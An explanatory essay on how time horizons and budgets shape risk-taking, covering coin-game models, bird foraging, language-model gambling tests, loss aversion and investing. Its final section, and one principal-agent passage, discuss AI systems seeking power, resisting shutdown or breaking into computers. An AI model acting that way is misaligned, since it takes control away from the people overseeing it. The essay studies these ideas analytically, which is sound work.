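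Testing like this requires a good measure of success, which may be hard to find outside a simulation. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, illustrate this with a hypothetical self-driving car. If its horizon is too short, it might brake hard just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. If its horizon is too long, it might crawl well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a busy junction miles away. Its speed also depends on the rewards, because a car that lost enough reward for holding up traffic would drive faster. Gilbert and colleagues note that driving involves several horizons at once, from reacting to an obstacle, through overtaking and merging, to planning the whole route.

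## Does an agent with little time left take more risks?

An agent with little time left has good reason to gamble if it is also running out of whatever keeps it going, such as money or food, but usually not if it has plenty in reserve. If running out of money ends the game, even an agent that values every dollar equally and wants only the highest expected total can act as if it loved or feared risk. Economists often attribute caution to an agent's tastes instead. A cautious person, for example, gets less out of a second $1,000 than out of the first, so a fair bet looks bad to them.

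*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that starts with a budget, which changes with each reward or loss. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and earns nothing more. The agent also has *limited liability*, meaning it does not bear losses larger than what it has left. If a company with $1 million loses $10 million, its shareholders lose the $1 million and somebody else loses the rest.

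### A game with two coins

In one of their examples, an agent starts with $1 and plays a fixed number of rounds. In each round it flips either a silver coin, which pays $1 however it lands, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Silver therefore pays $1 more per flip on average than gold.

If only one round is left, silver leaves the agent with $2. Gold leaves it with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, so the agent should flip gold. More generally, with a budget of b dollars (up to $10) and one round left, gold leaves an average of (b + 10)/2 dollars and silver leaves b + 1. Gold is better if b is below 8.

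Backward induction from this last round gives the best move in longer games. Suppose three rounds are left. If the agent flips the silver coin, it has $2 and two rounds to go. Its best play from there is to flip each coin once, in either order, which leaves it with $13 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $6.50.

If the agent flips gold first, it goes bankrupt half the time and otherwise has $11 with two rounds left. Its best move is then to flip gold again. If it wins, it has $21 and takes a safe dollar in the last round, for a total of $22. If it loses, it has $1 with one round left, which we have just seen is worth $5.50. These average $13.75, more than the $13 it would have after flipping silver twice. The agent survives the first round only half the time, so flipping gold first is worth $6.875, which makes it the better first move.

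The plan is still very risky. The agent ends up with nothing 62.5% of the time, whereas three silver flips would leave it with $4 for certain.

With ten rounds left, an agent that chooses silver every time finishes with $11 for certain. If it flips gold first and wins, it has $11 and nine rounds left, and its best plan is to collect nine safe dollars and finish with $20. It wins only half the time, so flipping gold first yields $10 on average, and silver is the better first move. The table gives the expected final wealth after each first move, assuming the agent plays as well as possible afterwards.

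| Rounds left | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 2 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 4 | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| 5 | $7.63 | $7.72 |
| 8 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 9 | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

The two moves are also equally good with six or seven rounds left, and silver is strictly better from nine rounds on.

An agent that starts cautiously may still gamble later. With twelve rounds, its best plan is to flip silver ten times and then, with $11 and two rounds left, flip gold. The gamble was part of the plan from the start, so this isn't time inconsistency.

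### What the agent gains and what it puts at risk

The value of an action to this agent has two parts. If the agent has budget b and takes action a, the value is

Q(b, a) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) V(b′)

where R is the immediate reward, b′ is the budget afterwards, and V(b′) is the most the agent can expect to gain in the remaining rounds. The sum covers only positive values of b′, because a bankrupt agent has no remaining rounds.

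Gold has the higher expected immediate reward because the agent ignores any loss beyond its balance, b. With $1, the agent expects to gain $1 from silver and 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 from gold, regardless of how many rounds are left. But flipping gold also puts the rewards from later rounds at risk. In the ten-round game, the nine later rounds are worth $9, and flipping gold gives up half of that, or $4.50, to gain an extra $3.50 now. In the last round, the agent has no future rewards to lose, so gold is the better choice.

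Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved general versions of these effects. Near the end, an agent with a small enough budget picks the action with the highest expected gains and ignores how bad its losses might be. Further from the end, an agent with a small budget picks the action most likely to let it survive another step, if that action improves its chances by more than a certain threshold. They proved a similar result for the chance of surviving to the end.

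The threshold depends on what the agent gives up by playing safe relative to the value of its future, so it should fall as the future gets longer. The argument for this last step is informal and depends on a poor agent being able to recover within a few rounds, since otherwise a long future would not be worth much to it.

An agent with a large budget is risk-neutral and picks whichever action has the highest average reward. A budget is always large enough if it covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round, which in the coin game means $30 with three rounds left and $10 with one. An agent plays safe when its budget is small and many rounds remain. The paper includes a sentence stating that large budgets and long horizons encourage risk aversion, but according to its own proof, a large budget makes the agent risk-neutral.

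A little more money can make an agent of moderate wealth bolder. With two rounds of the coin game left, the agent should flip silver if it has $9, gold if it has $11, and silver if it has $15. Losing on gold would end the game for an agent with $9, but an agent with $11 would still have $1 and could gamble again with only that $1 to lose.

Their main example is an AI assistant that keeps a running score of a user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if the score reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. It can give a moderate answer, which adds 10 with 90% probability and subtracts 20 otherwise. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which adds 10 with 95% probability and subtracts 100 otherwise. The average changes in score are 1, 7 and 4.5, so an assistant with a high score should give moderate answers.

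Now suppose the score is 10 and only one exchange is left. Neither bad outcome can lower the score by more than 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9. The assistant gives the detailed answer, which has the worst possible outcome of the three.

When its score is low and the conversation ahead is long enough, the assistant asks for more detail instead of giving the risky, detailed answer. This switch requires a much longer horizon than in the coin game, somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. The detailed answer ends the conversation only 5% of the time, whereas choosing gold bankrupts an agent with $1 half the time. A successful answer also adds 10 to the score at once, which would otherwise take ten requests for detail.

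### Should a hungry bird gamble?

Biologists studied a similar problem decades earlier. A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. It can feed from a steady source or from a variable one that gives the same amount on average. In 1981, Stephens proposed what biologists call the *energy-budget rule*. Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, sets it out in symbols. Let x₀ be the bird's present reserves, μ its average gain per hour, T the hours until dusk, and x_c the reserves it needs. The bird should choose the steadier food if and only if

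x₀ + μT > x_c

In other words, it should play safe if it expects to have enough by dusk, and gamble if it doesn't.

For example, suppose a bird has 70 units of energy, needs 100 by dusk, and gains 10 an hour on average. For simplicity, assume its reserves at dusk follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 units on the steady food and 20 on the variable food, however many hours remain.

| Hours until dusk | Expected reserves at dusk | Chance of survival, steady food | Chance of survival, variable food |
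|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110 | 98% | 69% |
| 2 | 90 | 2% | 31% |

With the same reserves, the bird should therefore take more risks when it has less time. A bird that already has 100 units and is still gaining should avoid risk however much time is left.

Autzen distinguishes two meanings of "risk": how widely outcomes vary, and how likely harm is. The hungry bird takes more of the first kind of risk to reduce the second, because gambling gives it the best chance of living until morning. The agent in the three-round coin game takes more of both kinds. It could avoid bankruptcy with certainty, but it accepts a 62.5% chance of bankruptcy because it values survival only as a way to earn more money.

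Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested the rule on four small songbirds. He kept each bird in an aviary at 10°C with ten hours of light, where it needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. After feeding for the first 90 minutes of the day, each bird still needed 602 seeds. He then withheld food for one to four hours and controlled how quickly the birds could eat afterwards. A bird could expect 900 more seeds that day at the generous setting and 270 at the meagre one.

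In each experiment, a bird chose between two feeding stations. One always gave the same number of seeds, say three, while the other gave either none or six with equal probability. The bird had 24 trials to learn what each station offered and then made 25 choices. Caraco counted 18 or more visits to one station as a preference.

At the generous setting, the birds preferred the constant station in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable station in 2. At the meagre setting, they preferred the variable station in 19 of 20. When the food on offer roughly matched their needs, they had no clear preference in 16 of 30 experiments. An earlier study of yellow-eyed juncos had found the same switch. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* credits that study with effectively starting this line of research.

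The variable station gave at most twice its average, so at the meagre setting even a bird that was lucky every time would have had only 540 seeds by the end of the day, fewer than the 602 it needed to keep its weight constant. A bird could presumably survive one night on less, but the birds may have been following a rough habit of gambling when hungry rather than working out their chances for that day. Caraco also reported a reviewer's doubt that animals would behave this way where food is always scarce. They might do better to use less energy and keep avoiding risk.

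Bateson (1997) described the rule as the most often tested prediction in its field, and most later tests did not support it. According to Autzen, a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that most studies do not show the switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* finds "only weak support" for the rule in an extensive literature.

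In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in risky patches than in steady ones when the patches were close together. When longer travel made food harder to get, they spent equal time in both. So the rats became less averse to risk in a poorer environment, as the rule suggests, but they never preferred the risky patches.

Kacelnik and El Mouden suspect that the rule fails partly because it assumes animals know the odds, when they have to learn them. The rule's two categories may also be too crude. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* proposes a gradual version, in which animals become indifferent again when their energy budget is very low or very high. This makes sense if survival is all that matters, because the choice barely changes the chances of a bird that is almost certain to live or almost certain to die. But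 it makes the juncos' strong preference at the meagre setting harder to explain.

The best choice also changes if the animal has a goal besides survival. Autzen describes a 1991 model by McNamara and colleagues in which an animal reproduces once its reserves reach a threshold, but may die first from causes other than starvation. If food is gradually building up its reserves, the animal should avoid variable food when it is close to starving and choose it when it is well fed. The more likely it is to die from other causes, the more it should gamble, because it has less time to reach the threshold. A short life expectancy can therefore justify risks even for an animal with plenty in reserve. This does not happen in the coin game, which has no threshold, so an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich agent as to a poor one.

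### Do language models gamble near the end?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models, as an illustration and not as a statistical test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were not. With ten rounds, all five chose silver first. With three rounds, the reasoning models chose gold first and the other two chose silver. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer quickly, they chose silver as well.

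The models' choices match the theory, but their written reasoning is weaker. For the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both calculated the correct values for the two moves, and o3 pointed out that its balance couldn't fall below zero. But in the ten-round game, Gemini subtracted the full $10 for a loss even when it had only $1, so it calculated the expected gain from flipping gold first as $4.50 instead of $9. By that calculation, silver would be the better first move in a game of any length, including the one where Gemini had chosen gold.

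The prompt was also ambiguous, because it stated that play would stop if the money ran out but not that the player wouldn't have to repay the debt. A player who would still owe $9 after losing should choose silver even with three rounds left. Several of the models wrote that a loss would leave them at −$9, so some of those that chose silver may have been solving a version of the problem in which the debt had to be repaid.

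Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with poker in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Six newer models played no-limit Texas hold'em in blocks of 100 hands. In one part of the study, a single model started with 1,000, 500 or 100 chips while its opponents had the usual 1,000, with ten runs at each level. Most models joined fewer hands when they were short of chips. GPT-5.4 kept joining but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed.

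Rong and colleagues note that there was no general "last-stand" response. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the models weren't told how many hands were left and so couldn't adjust their risk-taking to the time remaining. Poker also limits what a player with few chips can win, because each opponent only has to match what that player puts in. Such a player has no equivalent of the gold coin, which pays $10 to an agent that can lose only $1.

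Language models may also take risks for reasons largely unrelated to this kind of calculation. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that prompts telling a model to set its own goals, or to maximise its reward, increased bankruptcies when the model could choose how much to bet. In a separate investment task with fixed bets, the bankruptcy rate across six models rose from 5.8% to 46.5% as the permitted stake rose from $10 to $70. None of these experiments shows how a current model behaves as the last round approaches. Testing this would require keeping the money and odds the same, varying only the number of rounds, and stating who pays the debts.

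### Whose horizon, and whose losses?

An agent often acts for someone else, whom economists call its *principal*. Even if both want the principal to make as much money as possible, they can disagree about what to do because they count the money over different periods.

Suppose the principal cares about all ten rounds of the coin game, but the agent plans only three rounds ahead, because its designer set it up that way or because longer plans take too much computation. The agent flips gold first. If it wins and then plays safe, the principal ends up with $20, and if it loses, the principal gets nothing. Silver would have given the principal $11 for certain.

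The principal could lengthen the agent's horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed before the agent switches to a safer action is roughly proportional to

(value of the game to the agent) / (difference in the chance of survival)

If the safer action makes survival only slightly more likely, the agent needs a much longer horizon to choose it. This fits the examples above, where the chance of survival differs by 50 percentage points for an agent with $1 in the coin game, but by only 5 between giving the detailed answer and asking for more detail.

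An agent with a longer horizon than its principal causes the opposite problem. An assistant protecting a long future conversation might keep asking for more detail when the user wants an answer now. Its incentive to keep operating is related to the worry that AI systems might resist being switched off, though here the agent only avoids running out of resources.

A principal and an agent who care about the same period can still disagree if the principal has to pay the debts. With $1 and one round left, the agent gains $4.50 on average by choosing the gold coin. The principal gains or loses $10, which averages to nothing, so it would have preferred the silver coin's $1.

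Increasing the penalty for losing does not deter an agent that already stands to lose everything it has. An agent with $1 loses $1 whether the gold coin costs $10 or $10,000. Likewise, if its score can't fall below zero, the assistant with a score of 10 loses 10 whether a furious user counts as −100 or −1,000.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal should reward safe outcomes instead. They prove that a large enough bonus always works if some other action has no possible outcomes in common with the risky one. In the last round of the coin game, the agent with $1 would switch to silver if silver paid more than $4.50.

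The assistant could get a bonus for a neutral reaction, which it can produce only by asking for more detail. With a score of 10 and one exchange left, the bonus would have to raise the value of that reaction from 1 to more than 9. The assistant would then end the conversation with a vague question, even though a moderate answer would have been better for the user. If the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, a bonus might not work at all, because the moderate and detailed answers can both satisfy the user, so rewarding satisfaction makes both more attractive.

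They go slightly too far in describing rewarding safe outcomes as the only option, because a principal can also make gambling less attractive by reducing what the agent gets for winning. With $1 and one round left, the agent would choose the silver coin if a win on the gold coin paid less than $3.

Penalties fail here because the agent can't lose more than its budget. The law may set that limit for a company, but the designer of a computer program can often remove it by counting the whole loss against the program's reward, even when the money has run out. In the three-round game, starting with gold would then gain $1 on average and starting with silver would gain $3, so the agent would choose silver. A larger penalty would discourage gold further.

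## Should an agent take more risk when it has more time or checks results less often?

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One turned it down because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that the two answers contradict each other.

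A hundred bets gain the colleague $5,000 on average, and he loses money overall only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.0004. People often use the same reasoning to argue that an investor with many years ahead can take more risk, because the good and bad years will average out.

But adding more bets makes the total less predictable in dollars, as the table shows.

| Bets | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of losing overall | Worst possible loss |
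|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $50 | $150 | 50% | $100 |
| A hundred | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | $10,000 |
| A hundred, each a hundredth of the size | $50 | $15 | 0.04% | $100 |

Samuelson thought his colleague really wanted the last row, where he wins $2 or loses $1 on each toss. Dividing a risk into small independent pieces makes it safer. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss, so each owner of the company becomes safer only if the number of owners doubles too.

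Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off, which would justify taking the hundred bets. But someone following this rule would also accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. They could also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What does Samuelson's proof assume?

Suppose the colleague cares only about his final wealth and picks the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is how much he values each level of wealth. Suppose also that he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, from $10,000 less than he has now to $20,000 more.

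The hundredth bet lowers his expected utility no matter how much he has after the first 99, so taking 100 bets is worse for him than taking 99. By the same argument, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to none. The proof works even if he has to commit to all 100 bets in advance.

Samuelson warned that the assumption about wealth might not hold. If the colleague would accept the bet when he was richer, and losses at lower levels of wealth were bearable, he might be right to refuse one bet but accept a long series.

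The assumption is much stronger than it looks. If he refuses the bet at some level of wealth, the last $100 he has is worth more to him than the next $200. If he refuses at every level in the range, the same is true of each $100 in turn, and the value of extra money shrinks so fast that he would also have to refuse a coin toss that either wins $20,000 or loses $200. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so someone who refuses Samuelson's bet is probably not thinking only about final wealth. The colleague's own explanation was about how losses feel.

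### Why might the horizon make no difference?

In 1969, Samuelson and Robert Merton separately studied how an investor should divide her savings between stocks and a safe asset. According to Benartzi and Thaler's summary, if each year's returns are independent of the last, then for a broad range of utility functions she should keep the same fraction in stocks whatever her horizon. For example, if she wants mostly stocks at 35, she should still want mostly stocks at 64.

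The result applies to investors with *constant relative risk aversion*. Such an investor gives the same answer to a gamble on 10% of her wealth whether she is rich or poor. If she can adjust her investments continuously, the best fraction to hold in stocks is

(μ − r) / (ρσ²)

where μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the safe return, σ is the standard deviation of stock returns, and ρ measures how risk-averse she is. With a premium (μ − r) of 6% a year, σ of 20% and ρ of 3, this is 0.06 / (3 × 0.04), or 50%, for one year or for thirty.

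Suppose she holds a fraction x of her savings in stocks for T years. The extra return is worth x(μ − r)T to her, and the risk reduces that value by ½ρx²σ²T. Both amounts are proportional to T, so a longer horizon changes how much she gains but not which x is best. In the example, holding half her savings in stocks is worth as much to her as an extra 1.5% a year for certain. Holding all of them in stocks is worth no more to her than holding none, because the risk cancels out the whole premium.

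According to Benartzi and Thaler, most investors find this result hard to believe because stocks become more likely to beat bonds as the years pass. With the numbers above, and returns that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an investor who held only stocks would have a 42% chance of doing worse than the safe asset over one year and a 14% chance over thirty. But the possible shortfalls also get larger. In the unluckiest 1% of cases, she would end up at least 35% behind the safe asset after one year and at least 74% behind after thirty. With constant relative risk aversion, the larger shortfalls matter just enough to offset their lower probability.

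Several things can make the horizon matter again. One is that stock returns may revert to the mean, so that poor years tend to follow good ones. For example, if the correlation between one year's return and the next is −0.3, the variance over two years is 30% lower than if the years were independent. An investor who chooses a single stock allocation for both years should then hold roughly 71% in stocks instead of 50%.

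Uncertainty about the premium has the opposite effect. Suppose she expects a premium of 6% but is unsure of it, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the true premium is lower than she thinks, it is lower every year, so the mistake adds little risk over one year but a lot over thirty. If she must choose one fraction for the whole period and learns nothing along the way, she should hold about 50% in stocks if the period is one year, but only about 38% if it is thirty.

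Future wages also affect how much of their savings people should put in stocks. Suppose a 35-year-old has savings of $100,000 and expects wages that are as safe as a bond and worth another $100,000 today. To hold half of her total wealth in stocks, she has to put all her savings into them. If she reaches 64 with $400,000 saved and almost no wages to come, she needs to put only about half of her savings into stocks. A stockbroker whose wages fall with the market might do better to start with a small share of savings in stocks. An agent's risk-taking can also depend on the time left if it could be ruined or could leave its losses to someone else.

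Young people may therefore have good reason to hold more stocks than old people, but the reason comes from their wages or from how returns behave, not from a long horizon alone.

### Should an agent with a long horizon maximise growth?

Some writers argue that a long horizon does determine how much risk to take. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any fraction f of her wealth on Samuelson's coin. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If she bets half her wealth every time, each win doubles it and each loss halves it. Her expected wealth grows by 25% per bet, but with equal numbers of wins and losses she ends up with the amount she started with.

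John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. For this coin, the rate per bet is

½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

which is highest when she bets a quarter of her wealth. With equal numbers of wins and losses, her money then grows by about 6% per bet. By contrast, a gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should bet everything every time, although a single loss would leave her with nothing.

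Over a long enough series of bets, someone who maximises the growth of their wealth is almost certain to end up ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction of theirs. The physicist Ole Peters has made a related argument for maximising growth. An expected value averages over many imaginary copies of the gambler, but a real gambler goes through only one sequence of wins and losses, each of which changes how much she can bet next. On this view, the way wealth compounds can explain her caution without assuming that she dislikes risk.

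Samuelson objected that being almost certain to end up ahead isn't enough to justify maximising growth, much as it wasn't enough to justify his colleague's hundred bets. Ross (1999) makes a similar objection. Maximising growth is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which means having constant relative risk aversion with ρ = 1. Telling everyone to maximise growth therefore implies that every other attitude to risk is irrational.

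A more cautious gambler, with ρ = 3, should bet about 8% of her wealth each time, whether she plays once or a hundred times. After a hundred bets, the growth maximiser has an 86% chance of being ahead of her. With 50 wins, the growth maximiser multiplies her wealth by about 360, and the cautious gambler by about 26. But with only 40 wins, the growth maximiser loses 65% of her wealth, while the cautious gambler ends with two and a half times what she started with. The chance of 40 wins or fewer is about 3%. The cautious gambler can accept all these figures and still prefer to bet 8%.

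Maximising growth isn't always cautious, either. In the investment example, ρ = 1 gives a fraction of 150%, so the investor would borrow an amount equal to half her wealth and put everything into stocks. Ross adds that, for investors who care about their wealth at the end, the best policies approach those for constant relative risk aversion as the horizon grows. Logarithmic utility is only one case of constant relative risk aversion. A very long horizon may therefore move different investors towards holding a constant fraction in stocks, but it doesn't determine what that fraction is.

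### What happens when losses hurt more than gains please?

Samuelson's colleague makes more sense if he judges gains and losses as they come. Suppose a loss counts 2.5 times as much to him as a gain of the same size. One bet then scores

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

so he refuses it. If he judges two bets by their combined result, he has a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200, which gives

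0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25

He should therefore accept two bets if he looks only at the total. If he has to watch them one at a time, each scores −25 and he should refuse both. Samuelson's proof doesn't apply to him, because he doesn't judge the bets by his final wealth.

Benartzi and Thaler call the combination of loss aversion and frequent checking *myopic loss aversion*. They used it to explain why stocks have returned so much more than bonds. In one of their examples, stocks return an average of 8% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and a safe asset returns 1%. The table shows how an investor with a loss weight of 2.5 would score these assets over different evaluation periods, if returns follow a bell curve and we ignore compounding.

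| Evaluation period | Score for stocks | Score for the safe asset |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | −2.6 | 0.25 |
| One year | 1.1 | 1 |
| Five years | 33.2 | 5 |

An investor who checks her results every three months should avoid stocks, one who checks once a year should be nearly indifferent to holding them, and one who checks every five years should strongly prefer them. The calculation doesn't include her planning horizon, so someone saving for next Christmas and someone saving for retirement in thirty years should choose about the same investments if they both check once a year.

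To get the one-year estimate mentioned earlier, Benartzi and Thaler used actual American returns from 1926 to 1990 and a more detailed theory of how people judge gambles. They drew 10,000 returns at random for each evaluation period and looked for the period at which stocks and bonds were equally attractive. Under that theory, an investor who checks once a year should hold roughly half her money in stocks, which is close to what many pension savers did.

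The standard explanation, that investors dislike risk to their wealth, requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion (ρ) of more than 30. Someone with ρ = 30 would rather have a certain $51,300 to spend than equal chances of $50,000 or $100,000.

If all investors checked their portfolios less often, they would accept lower returns on stocks. Benartzi and Thaler calculate that the premium over bonds would fall from 6.5% a year with annual checks to 4.65% with checks every two years, 3% every five years and 1.4% every twenty. They call the 5.1-point difference between annual and twenty-year checks "the price of excessive vigilance".

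These calculations show only that the theory could explain the premium. Benartzi and Thaler chose the evaluation period to fit the data, then argued that a year was plausible because people file taxes and receive their fullest investment reports annually. The period that fits also depends on the details of the theory. A simpler formula with a loss weight of 2.25, for example, gives eight months.

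### Do people take more risk when they check less often?

Gneezy and Potters, in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997), tested whether people take more risk when they check results less often. Participants played nine rounds and received money to invest in each. An investment had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake, and otherwise the participant lost the stake. One group chose an amount and saw the result every round, while the other chose for three rounds at a time and then saw those results together.

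The people who chose and saw results less often invested more. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) puts the difference at 0.64 standard deviations among the 84 participants. It puts the difference at 0.4 for a 2005 study by Haigh and List, which used the same design with 118 participants and added professional traders.

Other researchers found similar behaviour in more realistic settings. In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003) let participants trade with one another. Prices of risky assets were significantly higher when participants got feedback less often and had less freedom to change their investments. *Myopic Loss Aversion*, a summary of a field experiment by the researchers who ran it, reports the effect in professional traders too.

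The original experiment doesn't fit the simple theory perfectly. One round of the gamble is unattractive to anyone who gives losses more than 1.25 times the weight of gains, and three rounds together are unattractive above a weight of about 1.56. Someone with a weight of 2.5 should therefore invest nothing, whichever group they are in. Schwaiger and colleagues use a weight of 1.6 in a more detailed model, and note that people with the usual estimated weight of 2.25 would reject both versions.

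Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, doubted that the effect of checking less often would carry over to ordinary investing. They gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real investment funds, and paid them whatever their investments were worth a year later. They paid half the participants to look at their returns every week and the other half to look every six months. People who looked less often didn't put significantly more into stocks. The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of more than a few percentage points.

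In a second experiment, they repeated the original gamble in a one-hour session and found the same effect. The effect disappeared when they changed the possible returns from +250% and −100% to +25% and −10%. It also disappeared with the original returns when participants had to wait for their results, which one group saw weekly and the other saw only after three weeks.

Schwaiger and colleagues responded with a much larger study of 2,245 students. They tested six versions of the experiment, varying the size of the returns, the number of rounds, and whether gains and losses carried over to the next round. In all six, people who made choices and saw results less often invested 7 to 12 percentage points more. The gap was 7.8 points in the version that carried gains over and used the same milder returns as Beshears and colleagues, and 12 points in the most realistic version, which had thirty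 rounds.

The milder returns therefore probably don't remove the effect, and earlier studies may have been too small to detect it. But the students typically finished in about ten minutes, so this study doesn't address the finding about delays. The effect also looks smaller than it first did. The differences in the six versions ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations, and two other recent studies, each with around 900 participants, found differences of 0.28 and 0.15.

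### Is it the checking or the choosing?

In Gneezy and Potters' experiment, the group that saw results less often also had fewer chances to change its investments, so either difference could have caused the effect. An earlier study by Bellemare and colleagues attributed it to feedback, according to *Myopic Loss Aversion, Personality and Gender* (2016). Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger varied the two separately in two large studies and concluded that the effect comes mainly from how often people can revise their investments (*Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, 2025).

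If this is right, it could explain why Beshears and colleagues found no effect in their year-long experiment, since participants could change their investments at any time, however often they had agreed to look. It would also change the practical advice, because sending investors fewer reports might do little, while asking them to commit for longer might lead them to take more risk.

Survey answers also raise doubts about the explanation based on painful losses. In their 2024 study, Schwaiger and colleagues asked 982 of the students how they felt about their investments. Those who saw every result separately were slightly less satisfied on average, but they weren't significantly more worried and didn't think losses were more likely. In the most realistic version of the study, students who saw results less often thought losses were larger and more likely. The survey doesn't support the explanation,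 though people might still dislike losses in the way it requires without saying so.

Whether an agent *should* check less often depends on what it values. If it cares only about its final wealth, seeing its results can't make it worse off, because it can always ignore them. It may also learn something useful, as in the earlier slot machine example. An investor who feels each loss has a reason to check less often, and if she thinks these feelings lead her to hold too few stocks, she also has a reason to commit in advance.

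A temporary loss can harm an institution. Benartzi and Thaler point out that many universities spend a fixed percentage of their endowment's average value over the past few years, so a long fall in the market forces them to cut programmes even if the endowment eventually recovers. The people in charge may also leave long before the recovery. A pension fund can last as long as its company, but its manager has to report returns regularly and doesn't expect to keep the job for ever.

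### Are distant risks less frightening?

An agent's willingness to take a risk also seems to depend on how soon it will face that risk. *Anxiety in the Face of Risk* (Eisenbach and Schmalz, 2013) reviews experiments in which people were more cautious about risks they were about to face than about the same risks further in the future. It gives the example of someone who signs up for a parachute jump weeks ahead, then looks out of the plane's door and decides not to jump.

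In one of these experiments, some students agreed to tell a joke in front of their class the following week for $1. When the time came, 67% of them backed out, while nobody who had refused changed their mind. In another, participants chose their dose in what they believed was a drug trial, where a higher dose paid more but made side effects more likely. They chose higher doses for the next day than for the same day. The difference disappeared when they could revise their choice the next day, so some may have expected to lose their nerve.

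Stage fright and fear of jumping are unpleasant in themselves, so these cases don't isolate attitudes to risk. Experiments with money do this better. Noussair and Wu offered people the same choices between safer and riskier lotteries, with real payments either immediately or in three months. People who were more cautious about the immediate lotteries outnumbered those who were more cautious about the later ones by four to one.

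Impatience alone can't explain why an agent would plan to gamble later but choose the safe option now. Suppose someone can have $1 for certain or a 50% chance of $3, and both options pay on the same day. A discount factor multiplies the value of both by the same amount, so it can't change which is better. Eisenbach and Schmalz produce the reversal by using two utility functions, with a more risk-averse one for the present. For example, if an agent values immediate money by its square root, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, against 1 for the safe dollar, so it takes the safe dollar. If it values later money in proportion to the amount, the gamble is worth 1.5 against 1, so it plans to gamble.

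Some of the results may have a simpler explanation. People may doubt that an experimenter will pay them in three months, which makes the safe option a gamble too, and less appealing. Eisenbach and Schmalz find it plausible that fear increases as a risk approaches, and cite studies that measured faster heart rates in people who expected an electric shock soon. But they make no claim about the cause, and their model doesn't depend on one.

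An agent like this is time-inconsistent even if it discounts exponentially. An investor who foresees that she will lose her nerve may pay someone else to hold her stocks. Eisenbach and Schmalz suggest that this could be one reason people pay for professionally managed funds, even though these funds tend to do worse than cheap ones that follow the market.

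## Do longer horizons give an agent reasons to seek power?

Money, tools and freedom of movement help with almost any goal, but acquiring and using them takes time. As with the factory upgrade, the investment is worthwhile only over a long enough horizon. Suppose an agent can go ten steps without earnings to double what it earns on every step after that. This is worthwhile if more than twenty steps remain or, for an agent that discounts future earnings, if its effective horizon is longer than about 15 steps.

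These thresholds are the same whether the agent is earning money, curing patients or collecting stamps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and surviving. This idea, called *instrumental convergence*, is central to the worry that AI systems might take power from people.

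In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that an AI has this reason to seek power only if it cares about consequences over a period long enough to get the power and use it. An AI with a coding task due in ten minutes might in principle benefit from breaking into other people's computers, but it may not have time. The period required depends on how fast the AI can work. Carlsmith expects the most worrying cases, which involve large amounts of power, to require a fair amount of patience.

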